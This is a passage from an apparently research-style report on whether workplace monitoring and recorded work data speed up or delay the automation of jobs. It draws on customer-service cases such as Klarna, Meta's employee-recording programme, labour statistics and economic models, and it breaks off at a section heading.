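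Salesforce says it moved hundreds of support engineers to other parts of the business and left some vacancies unfilled. The transfers account for only a fraction of the 4,000 jobs, and Salesforce does not say how many of the rest it left vacant and how many it cut through redundancies.

Unfilled vacancies could account for many of the lost jobs. In American call centres, between 30% and 45% of agents leave each year, according to the trade magazine Contact Center Pipeline (2026). If 30% of Salesforce's support staff left each year, which may be too high for engineers, the company could have gone from 9,000 to 5,000 in less than two years without dismissing anyone, and a count of layoffs would miss the whole reduction.

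Both companies also had reasons to advertise large savings. Salesforce sells the AI agents it was describing, and Klarna was preparing to sell its shares to the public.

### Manuals, recordings or a general model?

Siemiatkowski's account of how Klarna built its assistant matters more for the claim than the number of agents it replaced. The company used a model from OpenAI and retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program looks up relevant documents and gives them to the model along with the customer's question. Siemiatkowski compares the model to an employee who arrives every morning having forgotten everything about Klarna. The manuals therefore had to be detailed enough that anyone could answer a question correctly by working through them, however slowly. The German engineering company in Schaupp's research set almost the same standard for its assembly instructions.

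Klarna's existing manuals left out much of what its agents knew, because the writers had assumed that agents would learn the rest in training sessions. Braverman would have expected managers to take over that knowledge long before the machine arrived. Klarna's managers took over much of it because they were building the machine, and Siemiatkowski says the better instructions then helped the human agents too.

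He does not mention training the model on recorded chats, but Klarna may still have used them, because he says he is "a bit cagey" about the details, which he considers an advantage over competitors. The company certainly used what it knew about its agents' performance, since it wanted customers to be at least as satisfied with the assistant as with a person.

Scripts had already led to a limited form of automated service. Taobao's customers first talk to a chatbot that looks up their orders and offers solutions from a fixed list. If none of them works, customers can go on to a human agent. A manager who has written down the common problems and the approved response to each has already designed much of such a program. But a fixed list helps only the customers whose problems are on it. Siemiatkowski says that the chatbots of the previous ten years were so bad that some customers still begin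 by typing "Agent" to get a person.

Call centres had scripts in the 2000s, but scripts alone were not enough to automate far more of their work. That became possible with language models that can identify a customer's problem however it is worded, an ability that comes mostly from training on public text. An employer still has to supply the facts such a model lacks, such as the refund rules and the state of an order, most of which are in manuals and databases.

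Recordings can add information that nobody thought to write down, such as the exceptions that experienced agents make or the odd names that customers give to a product. They may also show which questions the manual fails to answer. How much recordings improve an automated system is unknown, because no company has published a comparison of systems trained with and without them. For example, two insurers could buy the same model and give it equally good manuals, and one could also train it on ten years of recorded calls. If the second insurer's system resolved only slightly more calls, the recordings would have made little difference. Recordings would probably help most in technical support, where agents discover solutions that are in no manual, and least with questions about delivery dates.

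In the published evidence, the systems that clearly learned from agents' conversations assist agents. According to the most detailed account of a system that took over conversations, that system relied on a general model and manuals.

### Are call-centre jobs disappearing?

The number of call-centre jobs in the world has started to fall. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, puts employment 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Employment was lower than a year earlier in each of the last eight quarters, after no year-on-year declines from 2009 until then. In the United States, official figures quoted by Contact Center Pipeline show that the number of customer service representatives fell 3.7%, from 2,859,000 in 2023 to 2,753,000 in 2026.

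In the Philippines, one of the industry's main centres, employment has by contrast grown. The country's trade association for the industry reported that contact centres and related business services added about 60,000 workers in 2025, an increase of about 3.7%, to reach 1.68 million. *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported in August 2026 that call-centre employment overseas was still rising fast.

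These figures are compatible, because the Philippine total covers more than call centres and stops at the end of 2025, and one country can gain jobs while the world loses them. The fall began in rich countries, so companies may have moved some of the lost jobs to places such as Manila. But moving a job abroad doesn't reduce the global total, so this can't explain the worldwide decline unless Revelio's data leave out a larger share of workers in the countries that gained jobs.

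The timing makes AI a plausible cause. Revelio found that before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, call-centre employment in middle-income countries followed the same trend as other office and administrative jobs. Afterwards it stalled or fell while other white-collar employment kept growing. This comparison rules out a general slump in office work, but not another cause specific to customer service. For example, companies may have improved their websites so fewer people needed to call, or fixed the faults that people called about.

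Growth in the Philippines doesn't rule out an effect from AI either. The economist JC Punongbayan points out in The Straits Times that firms can cut some jobs while adding others, and that they might have hired more people without AI. American proposals to discourage companies from moving call centres abroad may hold back hiring too. The industry has lowered its 2028 target from 2.5 million workers to at most 2.14 million, but Punongbayan thinks the cut may partly correct an overambitious goal.

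Even proof that AI caused the whole decline would not show whether algorithmic management had prepared these jobs for automation, because short conversations about familiar problems would suit a language model even if nobody had ever scripted or recorded them. A better test would compare call centres that do the same work and use the same models but differ in how long they have kept recordings or how tightly they script their agents.

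### The four tests in customer service

In customer service, management tools came before automation more clearly than in driving or warehousing. Call distributors, scripts, time targets and stored recordings were in use for decades before companies used language models to answer customers. The exception is the kind of detailed manual that Klarna needed but did not have until it started to automate.

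Developers trained AI assistants on past conversations at Alibaba and at the company that Brynjolfsson and his colleagues studied. Chatbots with fixed lists of solutions took over tasks largely as managers had defined them. But there is no documented case of a company training a system on its agents' recorded conversations and then using that system to replace them. Such cases may well exist without being documented, since companies have little reason to publish the details.

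Klarna's experience suggests that a company needs clear instructions to automate a large share of its chats, but does not need to rely on recordings. Those instructions do not have to come from years of scripting, because Klarna improved its own within months.

Similar methods have worked in technical support, online shopping and payments, which suggests that they can spread through most customer service done by text. Few other jobs consist mostly of words that the employer already stores. A nurse's notes or a plumber's invoices record that the work took place, but contain little about how the nurse or plumber did it.

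## Why do employers now record work expressly to train machines?

Some employers now record their staff for the stated purpose of training AI. One probable reason is that the records they already kept for managing people don't show how the work is done. Another is cost, since employers already pay staff for the work being recorded. The best-documented case is Meta, which for about nine weeks in 2026 recorded what its American employees typed, clicked and saw on their screens.

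### Nine weeks of recording at Meta

In April 2026, Reuters reported that Meta was installing software, under what it called the Model Capability Initiative, on US employees' work computers to record mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and some screenshots in a list of approved apps and websites. Meta said its models "need real examples of how people actually use" computers (Roytburg, 2026, *Meta will start tracking employees’ screens and keystrokes to train AI tools*). According to an internal memo, the models handled dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts poorly.

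That doesn't explain why Meta needed its own employees. Almost anyone can pick an item from a menu, and Wang and colleagues had recruited people through crowdsourcing platforms to record much the same actions. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, gave a different reason at a company meeting. In leaked audio quoted in WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program*, he said that "AI models learn from watching really smart people do things", and that Meta's staff were on average much more intelligent than the contractors it could hire. This makes sense only if Meta wanted its models to learn how employees think through a task as well as where they click. Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, had described a future in which AI agents "primarily do the work" and employees direct and review them, according to Platformer's *The week that Meta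 employees became training data*.

When an employee asked about opting out, Bosworth replied that there was no opt-out on a company laptop. Meta excluded its European staff, whom privacy and employment law protect from this kind of tracking. It promised not to use the data in performance reviews. In the same week, it announced that it would lay off about 8,000 people, or 10% of its workforce, and leave 6,000 vacancies unfilled. Many employees feared they were training their own replacements.

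The recordings could not have made those 8,000 people redundant, because Meta had barely begun to collect them. But the recording and the layoffs both fitted a larger plan. In January, executives began planning for AI to take over much of the daily work of thousands of employees and considered cutting some teams by as much as 60%, according to Politis' *Inside Meta's Failed Plan to Replace Staff with AI*, which summarises a Reuters investigation. Zuckerberg called off preparations for a second round of layoffs in May, and in July he told staff that AI agents had not improved as fast as he had expected.

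More than 1,800 Meta employees eventually signed a petition against the recording, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). They worried that it would capture passwords, immigration documents and credit card details, and some feared that Meta would use it to build systems to replace them. In June, Meta let employees pause the software for up to 30 minutes at a time.

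Later that month, a Meta engineer discovered that anyone in the company could open the collected data. The 45,000 exposed database tables included private conversations and information about employees' performance. WIRED's *Meta Pauses Employee-Tracking Program Following Internal Data Leak* reported that Meta suspended the programme while it investigated, though the company said it had no sign that any employee had looked at the data improperly. By mid-September Meta had not resumed the recording, and it indicated that participation would be optional if it did.

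### Did the recordings train a model?

Meta has not said whether it trained a model on the recordings, and public accounts conflict. In leaked audio, Zuckerberg spoke as if the company was already feeding them into a model. Bosworth was less specific in an interview with the chief executive of The Atlantic, saying only that a researcher working "downstream" with the data had put a transformed version of it in the wrong place. Meta's researchers had therefore at least begun processing the recordings, which they would have to do before training a model but might also do just to check the data's quality. Token Runner's *Teaching AI to Do Your Job* (2026) calls the accounts contradictory and does not choose between them.

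Explaining what was wrong with the data, Bosworth said that "variance is far more important than a high volume of the same thing," as quoted in The Next Web's *Meta CTO says employee-tracking data landed ‘where it wasn’t supposed to go’*. If 1,000 employees each filled in the same internal form ten times a day, they would produce 450,000 recordings in nine weeks, but a model may learn little from them after the first few hundred.

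If Bosworth is right, standardising work makes a single task easier for a machine to imitate, because people stop doing it in incompatible ways, but a year of recordings then contains fewer different situations. An employer who wants to automate one form might benefit from standardisation, while a company trying to build an agent for all kinds of office work would probably prefer messier records.

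Bosworth also had a reason to emphasise variety, because he used it to explain why Meta had widened the opt-outs. This made a concession to angry staff sound like a technical decision. He said the change came a couple of weeks after the launch, whereas The Next Web's *Meta will let employees stop being tracked* reports that the 30-minute pause came after two months and more than 1,500 signatures. His technical point still fits what is known about imitation learning.

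Meta also got training data from its employees by moving about 6,500 engineers and product managers into a unit that wrote coding puzzles and other problems its models could not yet solve, according to The State of AI. At first they had to join the unit or leave the company, but in June Meta gave them a choice. Meta told Reuters that the unit's data did help to train a model it released in July, according to TechSpot's summary of the Reuters report.

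These people had to stop their normal work to produce the data. Infrastructure and product teams lost 20% to 30% of their engineers to the task, according to Gergely in *Meta wanted to reduce teams by 60% because of AI*. Meta would have had less reason to accept that loss if recordings of normal work had given it all the data it wanted. But the comparison is loose, because solving coding problems and using menus are different skills, and a company might need separate data for each.

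### Copying a colleague from old messages

In China, some developers have used records that people had already left behind. In late March 2026, Zhou Tianyi, a 24-year-old researcher in Shanghai, built an AI agent called colleague.skill that imports a team's data from workplace apps such as Feishu and DingTalk. It could write weekly reports, carry out routine procedures and review code. Zhou wanted to preserve what the team knew, according to *How AI Is Mining Worker Data to Reshape the Labor Market* (2026), an investigation by the Chinese business magazine Caixin. Within days, the project had nearly 15,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, where a star is roughly a bookmark.

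An AI-generated summary that Caixin publishes with the article adds that other people began using the tool to copy their colleagues, which made Zhou uncomfortable. The summary uses the term "skill distillation" for turning employees' habits and decisions into AI agents, and divides the process into four steps:

1. The company collects data, such as mouse and keyboard traces and messages.
2. It cleans the data.
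3. It trains a model.
4. It puts the model to work and moves people into overseeing it.

The first three steps resemble how Wang and colleagues built their computer-use agent. The fourth automates some of an employee's tasks but leaves the employee, or someone else, to check the results. The summary also cites a software executive who said that companies had gone from testing such programmes in 2024 to replacing workers in 2026. One executive's account is weak evidence of how many jobs have been lost. GitHub stars measure curiosity about a tool more than its use.

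Colleague.skill is nonetheless a good example of records that existed before the machine that uses them. The team did not need new tracking software because it already had its messages. But people write to their colleagues to get work done, and most of those messages would exist even if no manager monitored anyone. The messages are also more informative about some tasks than others. A weekly report is largely a summary of what people told one another that week, whereas a message announcing that the server is working again may contain nothing about how somebody fixed it.

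### Head cameras in Indian factories

Few written records show what factory workers do with their hands, so anyone who wants to train a robot on their work has to film them. In *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs*, a report for the American broadcaster NPR, Hadid and Khandekar (2026) describe factory workers in India being asked to wear GoPro cameras on the job. The eventual aim is for robots to take over the work, though the reporters leave open whether this will succeed.

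A head camera can record much of what a warehouse scanner misses, such as which way up a part was lying and how the worker turned it over. If 100 workers wore cameras for eight hours a day, 25 days a month, they would record 20,000 hours of footage each month. Amin and colleagues started with tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations for their robots.

But the two kinds of data differ greatly. Amin and colleagues' demonstrators operated robots, so they recorded only movements a robot could make. A camera on a worker's head shows a human hand and doesn't measure how hard the fingers press. A robot also can't always copy what the hand does, as the Siemens engineers found with their packers. Bosworth's complaint about repetition could apply too. If all 100 workers sewed the same seam, most of the 20,000 hours would show the same few movements.

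Whether the footage counts as algorithmic management depends partly on who pays for it and on what terms. A robotics company that pays willing workers to wear cameras is buying demonstrations, much as it might by hiring people in a laboratory. A factory owner who also uses the footage to find slow workers is managing them with it. Even when workers are asked first, it is hard to tell whether they consent, because they may not feel free to refuse a supervisor.

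### People paid to demonstrate

Many people now produce training data for a living. Meta hired its employees to do something else, whereas these workers are paid specifically for their demonstrations or judgements. Token Runner describes doctors, lawyers and bankers who write tasks for AI systems and grade the answers. The American television programme *60 Minutes* put typical pay at between $20 and $200 an hour. Mercor, a platform that recruits such experts, says it pays them more than $2 million a day, enough for 20,000 hours of work at $100 an hour.

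Others earn much less. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the union AWU-CWA and its partner TechEquity, surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and found median pay of $15 an hour. About 52% believed they were training AI to replace other people's jobs, and 36% believed they were training it to replace their own. The second belief is plausible, because rating an AI system's answers is a task that another AI system might do.

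Recording employees at their normal jobs is cheaper than hiring people to produce training data. A company that recorded 10,000 employees for six hours a day would collect 60,000 hours of data daily. Hiring people to produce that much at $20 an hour would cost $1.2 million a day, but the employer already pays its staff and needs only the software. Uber's plan to gather driving data from cars carrying paying passengers is attractive for a similar reason.

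However, a developer can choose what a hired expert does. If a model keeps misreading a certain kind of contract, the developer can pay a lawyer to work through fifty of them and explain each decision. A recording of a lawyer's ordinary week might not include any contracts of that kind. The expert can also correct the model's mistakes.

Demand for this work changes as models improve. In September 2025 Elon Musk's xAI told its AI tutors that it no longer needed most of its generalists and laid off at least 500 people, though it planned to hire more specialists. Simple recordings of people using menus may lose their value too. By May 2026, a month after Meta started recording, Claude Opus 4.8 could complete most common desktop tasks without a demonstration.

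Developers also pay for work people have already done. In January 2026 OpenAI was reportedly asking contractors, through a company called Handshake AI, to upload real presentations and spreadsheets from previous jobs after removing anything confidential. Finished work can show a model what a good result looks like, though it omits most of the steps. A bank may hold both an analyst's spreadsheet and monitoring data on the hours the analyst spent at the keyboard, but only the spreadsheet would be much use to OpenAI.

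### More monitoring, or a sign that monitoring fell short?

Platformer describes Meta's programme as a continuation of Taylorism, and a good deal of evidence supports this view. The software captured keystrokes and screens, as workplace monitoring tools do, and Meta could impose it because the company owned the laptops. Meta's contractors, such as Facebook's content moderators, had already worked under close automated monitoring for years.

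Employers could later use data recorded for training machines to monitor workers. Meta promised to use the data only for training, but a company that stores every keystroke could easily work out who had been idle and when. The wish to automate the work would then have led to closer management, whereas the original claim assumes that closer management comes first.

But Meta wanted data to train agents that could use a computer, and did not announce the programme as a way to assign, rate or discipline anyone. Alexandr Wang, who now runs Meta's AI unit, said in 2024, when he was head of Scale AI, that "there's no pool of really valuable agent data that's just sitting around anywhere". Scale AI made its money by producing training data, so he had a commercial interest in saying this. Meta's decision to record its staff two years later is better evidence that he meant it.

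The money that AI developers spend on hired experts is weaker evidence that management records are inadequate. OpenAI may pay a banker for a demonstration only because it has no access to the bank's files. Meta was both the employer and the developer, so it could have used its employees' existing messages, code and activity logs, yet it still installed new software. Similarly, Uber already had records of billions of trips when it began fitting cars with sensors.

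The evidence therefore favours the view that employers now record work in order to automate it, at least for computer use and driving. Some older records may still be useful for training. Stored call-centre conversations have already helped to train assistants, and an employer that has spent years recording its staff's screens to monitor them may already have much of the data that Meta set out to collect. If developers start buying or using such archives, monitoring will have prepared the work for automation, even if no one intended it to. The archives probably lack something important for training if those employers have to start recording again.

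## Does algorithmic management hasten automation or postpone it?

Software that makes workers faster or cheaper weakens an employer's reason to replace them. Algorithmic management can therefore postpone automation even while it produces records that would help to automate the work. Many studies have found that employers automate sooner when labour is scarce or expensive, but there appears to be no study of whether firms that monitor their workers automate earlier or later than other firms.

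### Managing people instead of replacing them

The legal scholar Brishen Rogers argues that American employers often use workplace data to monitor workers more closely, or to hire them through contractors, instead of investing in machines. In *The Law and Political Economy of Workplace Technological Change* (Rogers, 2020), he points out that monitoring software costs less to install than robots because it needs little or no change to the building. American law also lets employers collect data on almost everything people do at work, usually without their consent.

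Monitoring may reduce pay as well as increase effort. Some economists think employers who can't see how hard people work pay above the going rate so that workers have something to lose by slacking off. Employers who can easily monitor effort have less reason to pay extra. Rogers's best evidence comes from Freelancer, a website where people bid for jobs. After it introduced a system that tracked keystrokes and other activity, clients relied less on bidders' reputations for effort, which helped newcomers find work. But the price of projects that paid for time worked fell by almost 7%.

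Data also makes it easier to use workers without employing them, which Rogers calls "data-driven fissuring". A company has less reason to keep work in-house once it can check what outsiders do from a distance, so it can hire contractors and avoid many of the costs of being an employer. FedEx tracked its drivers' speed, delivery times and seat belt use while classifying them as independent contractors. Rogers also cites a study in which cleaners who worked for subcontractors earned 15% less than those employed directly, and security guards 17% less.

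Rogers expects employers to invest more in productivity where workers can resist this kind of pressure. In Germany, works councils have limited monitoring in call centres, and agents tend to have broader jobs and more discretion than American agents. German companies that had to give workers more say in the boardroom also had more capital relative to labour.

This evidence shows that monitoring and outsourcing can make labour cheaper, but not that firms use them instead of automating. Rogers gives no example of an employer who rejected a suitable machine because monitoring had made labour cheap enough. Amazon, one of his main examples, both monitors and automates heavily. The German figures cover all kinds of equipment, much of which may not replace anyone.

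Rogers also thought in 2020 that machines would not be able to do most service jobs for a long time. If he had been right, employers could not have chosen machines over workers, so monitoring would not have postponed automation. Companies can now buy systems that drive taxis or answer customers, so monitoring's effect on that choice matters more than it did then.

### When both costs fall

Suppose a worker earns $20 an hour and completes 10 tasks an hour, so each task costs $2.00 in labour. A machine that does the task for $1.90 is cheaper. The employer then starts monitoring the worker, whose output rises to 12.5 tasks an hour. Labour now costs $1.60 a task, so the employer keeps the worker. But a developer uses records from the monitoring to cut the machine's cost to $1.40 a task, and the employer replaces the worker.

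In this example, monitoring only delayed the employer's purchase of the machine. The result is different if the machine initially costs slightly more than the worker. The last column of the table assumes a machine that costs $2.10 a task and improves by the same proportion.

| Stage | Labour cost per task | Machine that starts at $1.90 | Machine that starts at $2.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitoring | $2.00 | $1.90: buy it | $2.10: keep the worker |
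| Monitoring makes the worker faster | $1.60 | $1.90: keep the worker | $2.10: keep the worker |
| Records make the machine cheaper | $1.60 | $1.40: buy it | $1.55: buy it |

With the second machine, monitoring causes the automation, because an employer who never monitored anyone would have kept the worker at $2.00. An outside observer could not tell the two employers apart, even knowing the order of events, because each monitors a worker for a while and then buys a machine.

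A machine is cheaper than a worker per unit of output when *w* / γ > *R* / φ, where *w* is the hourly wage, *R* is the machine's hourly cost, and γ and φ are the hourly output of the worker and the machine. Monitoring raises γ, and usable records raise φ. If *w* and *R* stay the same, monitoring strengthens the case for the machine only if φ rises by a larger percentage than γ. It does here, because γ rises by 25% and φ by about 36%.

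The two effects also differ in timing. Workers may speed up in the week the software arrives, but a developer needs time to collect records, train a system on them and test it. Monitoring is therefore more likely to postpone automation at first and to hasten it later, if at all.

### What tips the balance

Monitoring that leaves no usable records, such as counting keystrokes, can only postpone automation, because it may make workers faster but can't make the machine that would replace them cheaper. Recording calls could do both.

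Lower wages can reverse the result. If monitoring also lowered pay by 7%, as on Freelancer, the worker would earn $18.60 an hour and each task would cost $1.49. The employer would still buy the $1.40 machine but not the $1.55 one. A minimum wage of $20 would prevent the pay cut, so the employer would buy either machine.

Monitoring may also drive people away. According to Scientific American, a meta-analysis found that all types of monitoring tended to increase stress at work. Suppose it costs $3,000 to recruit and train someone, and the average worker used to stay for 3,000 hours. Turnover then accounts for $1 of the $20 an hour. If monitored workers leave after 1,000 hours, turnover costs $3 an hour and each task costs $1.76 instead of $1.60, which cancels 40% of the saving. However, software that shows people what to do can also shorten training. If it cut the cost of replacing a worker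 to $1,000, turnover would cost $1 an hour again.

Regulation could hasten or postpone automation, depending on which use of the data it restricts. If a law let employers monitor workers' speed but not train machines on the records, labour would cost $1.60 a task and the machine would stay at $1.90 or $2.10, so the worker would keep the job. If the law instead let employers train machines on the data but not use it to set the pace, labour would still cost $2.00 and the machine would cost $1.40 or $1.55. Workers would have an easier time until the machine arrived, but the employer would have a stronger reason to buy it.

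### Do employers automate when labour is dear?

Much of the best evidence on labour costs and automation concerns industrial robots. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2021), in *Demographics and Automation*, found that countries whose workforces were ageing faster adopted more robots. In 2014 the United States had 8.4 robots per thousand industrial workers, compared with 13.8 in Japan, 17.1 in Germany and 19.7 in South Korea. They test the explanation that manual production work relies on younger and middle-aged people, who become scarce and expensive as a population ages.

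Ageing alone accounts for about 35% of the differences between countries in how many robots they added. To check that robots had not changed the age of the workforce, for example by discouraging young immigrants, Acemoglu and Restrepo predicted ageing from past birth rates and got very similar results. To check whether older countries were simply buying more machinery of every kind, they also looked at equipment that does not replace production workers in the same way, such as manual machine tools and computers, and found no effect of ageing.

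Restricting immigration has had a similar effect. At the end of 1964, the United States ended a programme that had brought Mexican workers, known as *braceros*, to American farms temporarily. Standard theory predicted that farm wages would rise. Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2018), in *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*, found no such rise, partly because farmers switched to different crops and to methods that needed less labour. The farmers needed machines that could harvest the crop, not records of how the braceros had picked it. Where there were no such machines, they could switch to a crop that machines could handle.

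Denmark is the opposite case. *Robots and Immigration*, which covers 1995 to 2019, found that firms there adopted fewer robots when the share of non-Western immigrants in their municipality rose. Algorithmic management, like immigration, may increase the supply of labour, because it lets employers hire people with little training, as the German retailer in Schaupp's study did. If so, it would also slow the adoption of robots.

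Minimum wages allow a closer comparison, because similar firms on either side of a state border can face different wage laws. *Minimum Wages and the Rise of the Robots* (2026), by Erik Brynjolfsson and four other economists, found that a 10% increase in the minimum wage made American manufacturers about 8% more likely to adopt robots. The 8% is relative to a low adoption rate, so if 50 firms would otherwise have adopted robots, about 54 would do so after the increase.

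Lichtenberg (2026), in *Top AI economist who found ‘significant and disproportionate impact’ on entry-level jobs*, reports that the economists followed roughly 240,000 firms from 1992 to 2021 and counted a firm as an adopter when it began importing robots. When they compared only firms in counties along state borders, the effect was 8.4%. Lichtenberg also describes a study of Turkey, where a 33.5% rise in the minimum wage in 2016 led medium-sized and large firms to use more robots. The study found no significant effect when it grouped firms of all sizes together, perhaps because small workshops don't have enough work for a robot, whatever they pay their staff.

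If falling labour costs worked the same way as rising ones, the 20% fall in the worked example would make a firm about 16% less likely to adopt robots. The real effect could be larger, because a 10% rise in the minimum wage increases a manufacturer's labour costs by much less than 10% if most of its staff already earn more than the minimum. But monitoring, unlike a minimum wage, can also change the machine, so this estimate covers only the labour-cost half of the comparison.

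The pattern does not hold in every industry. Zator's *Digitization and Automation* found that German firms typically invested more in automation and digital technology when ageing made workers scarce, and that the technology typically reduced employment. It mostly replaced workers in manufacturing and trade, but mostly made them more useful in IT and finance. In industries like these last two, cheaper workers may encourage a firm to buy more technology.

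Low wages also do little to protect jobs from software that costs almost nothing to run. *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026) found that the businesses that had spent the largest share of their budgets on online freelance marketplaces were more likely to replace labour with AI. The businesses most exposed to improvements in AI spent about 3 cents on it for every dollar of labour they replaced. At that ratio, the $2.00 task would cost 6 cents. A worker on $20 an hour would have to complete more than 330 tasks an hour to match that cost, which monitoring could not achieve.

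The freelance work may also have been easier to replace because clients had already divided and specified it. A business that pays someone to write one product description has defined the task and what it will accept, and it can switch to AI without dismissing anybody. The replacement of freelance work fits the task-structure mechanism, but it also fits the simpler explanation that writing, translation and design happen to suit both freelancers and language models.

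### Workers who remain useful because they produce data

A worker may be worth keeping because they supply training data. This is one of the main ideas in *Labor, Despite AI* (Chequer, Herkenhoff and colleagues, 2026), which links American firms' answers to a compulsory government survey with their workers' tax records. The paper concentrates on firms that adopted AI in 2021 or 2022 and compares workers in the same firm and year. Its main sample has about 900 firms.

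The researchers measured each occupation's exposure to AI using a method from Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), which compares descriptions of AI projects in online résumés with descriptions of the occupation's tasks. For example, if many résumés mention AI that does something close to a records clerk's tasks, records clerks count as highly exposed.

After a firm adopted AI, its most exposed workers' earnings grew about 2 to 3 percentage points more than their colleagues', and these workers were no more likely to have the very low earnings that suggest a layoff. But the results varied widely between firms. At firms that cut their workforces, exposed workers' earnings fell about 6 to 7% relative to others' by the second year after adoption.

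Of firms using AI, 37% said they intended to automate tasks that workers did, but only 6% said AI had reduced their workforce, and more than 10% said AI had increased it.

The model that Chequer and colleagues use to explain these results divides a worker's skills into those that data can replace and those it can't. As the person works, the firm gradually gathers data on the replaceable skills, and it can also buy data from outside. Once it has enough, it can use the data for that part of the job and keep the worker for the rest, or it can dismiss the worker and rely on the data alone. If it keeps the worker, it produces:

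(*h*^ρ + *d*^ρ)^(1/ρ) × (1 − κ)

Here *h* is the skill that data can't replace, *d* is the amount of data, and κ is the share of output used to run the AI. ρ measures how easily data can substitute for the worker's remaining skill, with 1 meaning perfect substitutes. Chequer and colleagues estimate that ρ is about 0.48 and κ about 0.46.

Suppose a worker has one unit of each kind of skill, and round ρ to 0.5. Before automation, the worker splits the day equally between the two and produces (√0.5 + √0.5)², or 2. When data takes over the replaceable part, the worker spends the whole day on the other part, and together they produce (√1 + √1)², or 4. After paying for the AI, 2.16 remains. The data alone would produce 0.54.

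If the worker receives 70% of what the firm produces, the firm keeps 0.60 before automation, 0.65 with both the worker and the data, and 0.54 with the data alone. It therefore keeps the worker, whose pay rises by 8%. If the worker receives 80%, the corresponding amounts are 0.40, 0.43 and 0.54, so the firm earns most by dismissing the worker. Again, a well-paid worker is at greater risk of dismissal than a low-paid one. These figures leave out the effect of the choice on later years, which the full model includes.

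In the model, some people with highly replaceable skills can also take short, well-paid jobs that last just long enough for the firm to collect the data it needs. Chequer and colleagues call these workers "pace setters". Experts who earn high hourly fees for demonstrating tasks to AI developers are in a similar position, although they know why they were hired.

Chequer and colleagues simulated large improvements in AI, including a 90% fall in the cost of adopting it and a ninefold rise in the share of skills it can replace. Long-run unemployment started at 4.5% and never exceeded 6.3% as long as data and workers' remaining skills complemented each other. When they made the two perfect substitutes and raised the share of replaceable skills ninefold, unemployment reached 14.8%. The optimistic result therefore depends heavily on ρ, which measures how easily data can substitute for those remaining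 skills. They estimated ρ from wage changes at firms that adopted AI in 2021 and 2022.

That is a serious limitation, because most of those firms chose their AI before ChatGPT existed. Chequer and colleagues acknowledge that their survey may not capture the effects of modern language models, and they plan to repeat the analysis with firms that adopted chatbots. A system that can do most of a job on its own may complement the worker much less than the prediction software of 2021 did.

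The study also offers little evidence about closely monitored workers. The most exposed occupations include health-records specialists, economists and management analysts. The tax records cover earnings but don't show whether anyone recorded these people's work or trained a system on it, and wages might have risen simply because AI made them more productive. Exposed workers gained more in occupations where firms did their own AI research, as one would expect if firms needed their help to develop it. But aerospace and electrical engineers ranked highest among those occupations.

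In an earlier round of the survey, 9% of firms that had tested AI between 2016 and 2018 said that poor access to data had held them back, 8% blamed unreliable data and 24% blamed the cost. The firms that blamed unreliable data employed 36% of the workers in the group, which suggests the problem was more common among large firms. Better records of work might have helped some of the firms with data problems, but the survey didn't ask what kind of data was missing.

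Narrow jobs may offer less protection than the average result suggests. Hampole and colleagues found that when AI could do only a few of an occupation's tasks, workers could put their effort into the others, which offset some of the fall in demand. A support agent who also trains new staff can do more training when a program takes over the password resets. An agent whose employer has already narrowed the job to password resets has no other tasks to move to. Fragmentation could therefore make automation more harmful to workers even if it did not speed automation up.

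### A study that could settle the question

Existing research addresses related questions but not this one. In *Contested Transparency*, Belloc, Burdin and colleagues investigate how employee representatives affect the use of digital monitoring, but not whether monitored workplaces later automate. Chequer and colleagues use survey questions that cover AI but not monitoring.

A good study would need workplaces that do the same work but differ in how closely they monitor it, for reasons unrelated to their plans for automation. A company that runs hundreds of call centres could create these differences by introducing new software in a random order. It could leave one group of centres unchanged, give a second group software that only measures speed, and give a third the same software plus full recordings of calls and screens. Half the centres in each group could also split agents' jobs into narrower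 ones.

Comparing the first two groups would show whether faster workers postpone automation. Comparing the second and third would show what the recordings add, because agents in both would work under the same targets. The split jobs would test the task-structure mechanism separately. Researchers would have to record which tasks machines took over and when, along with wages, turnover and output per hour, for perhaps five years. A one-year study might cover only the period when monitoring makes people faster but nobody has yet used the recordings to build a machine.

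If a randomised trial were impossible, researchers could use a change in the law instead. If one state banned employers from keeping recordings of individual workers and its neighbour did not, they could compare workplaces in the counties on either side of the border, as Brynjolfsson and his co-authors did for the minimum wage.

Either version could still give the wrong answer if developers sold the resulting machine to everyone. Suppose they used recordings from the third group to build the $1.40 machine. A centre that had never monitored anyone would save 60 cents a task by buying it, while a monitored centre, where labour costs $1.60, would save only 20 cents. The unmonitored centres might then automate first, and monitoring would appear to slow automation even though it had supplied the data for the machine.

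To avoid this mistake, the developer would have to build two versions of the system, one trained on the recordings and one not, and randomly choose which centres get each version. This second experiment would take far less time than the first, and a large software supplier could run it with data it already has.

The first experiment would have to be large. If 20% of unmonitored centres automated a given task within five years and monitoring raised that to 30%, researchers would need about 290 centres in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If monitoring raised it only to 22%, about the size of the effect in the minimum-wage study, they would need about 6,500 in each group. Few companies have that many sites, so an effect that small would probably show up only in a national survey of both what employers record and what they automate.

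## What happens when workers know that their work trains a replacement?

If a company recorded some of its call centres to test whether recordings speed up automation, the agents might guess the purpose and change how they worked. Experiments suggest that some people share less once they learn that records of their work can train AI, although most still agree to share. Few current laws on algorithmic management cover training machines on workers' records.

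### How much help does the employer need?

Employers can collect some records with almost no cooperation from workers. Scan times accumulate as long as people do their jobs, and a call-centre agent cannot keep much out of a recording without serving the customer badly.

Other training material exists only if workers help, for example by explaining the unwritten rules that Klarna's manuals left out or by replacing an AI assistant's bad draft with a good one. A worker who doesn't want to help can write a vague explanation, or phone a colleague instead of using the company's chat. At the German logistics company, some workers reportedly left their sensors off.

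Ekelhart and colleagues point out, however, that when people work through an AI assistant, withholding expertise from it may mean giving up the tool. A novice support agent who did so would lose the help that made novices much faster in Brynjolfsson and Li's study. An engineer who knows an old system by heart could keep quiet and lose much less.

### An experiment with two videos

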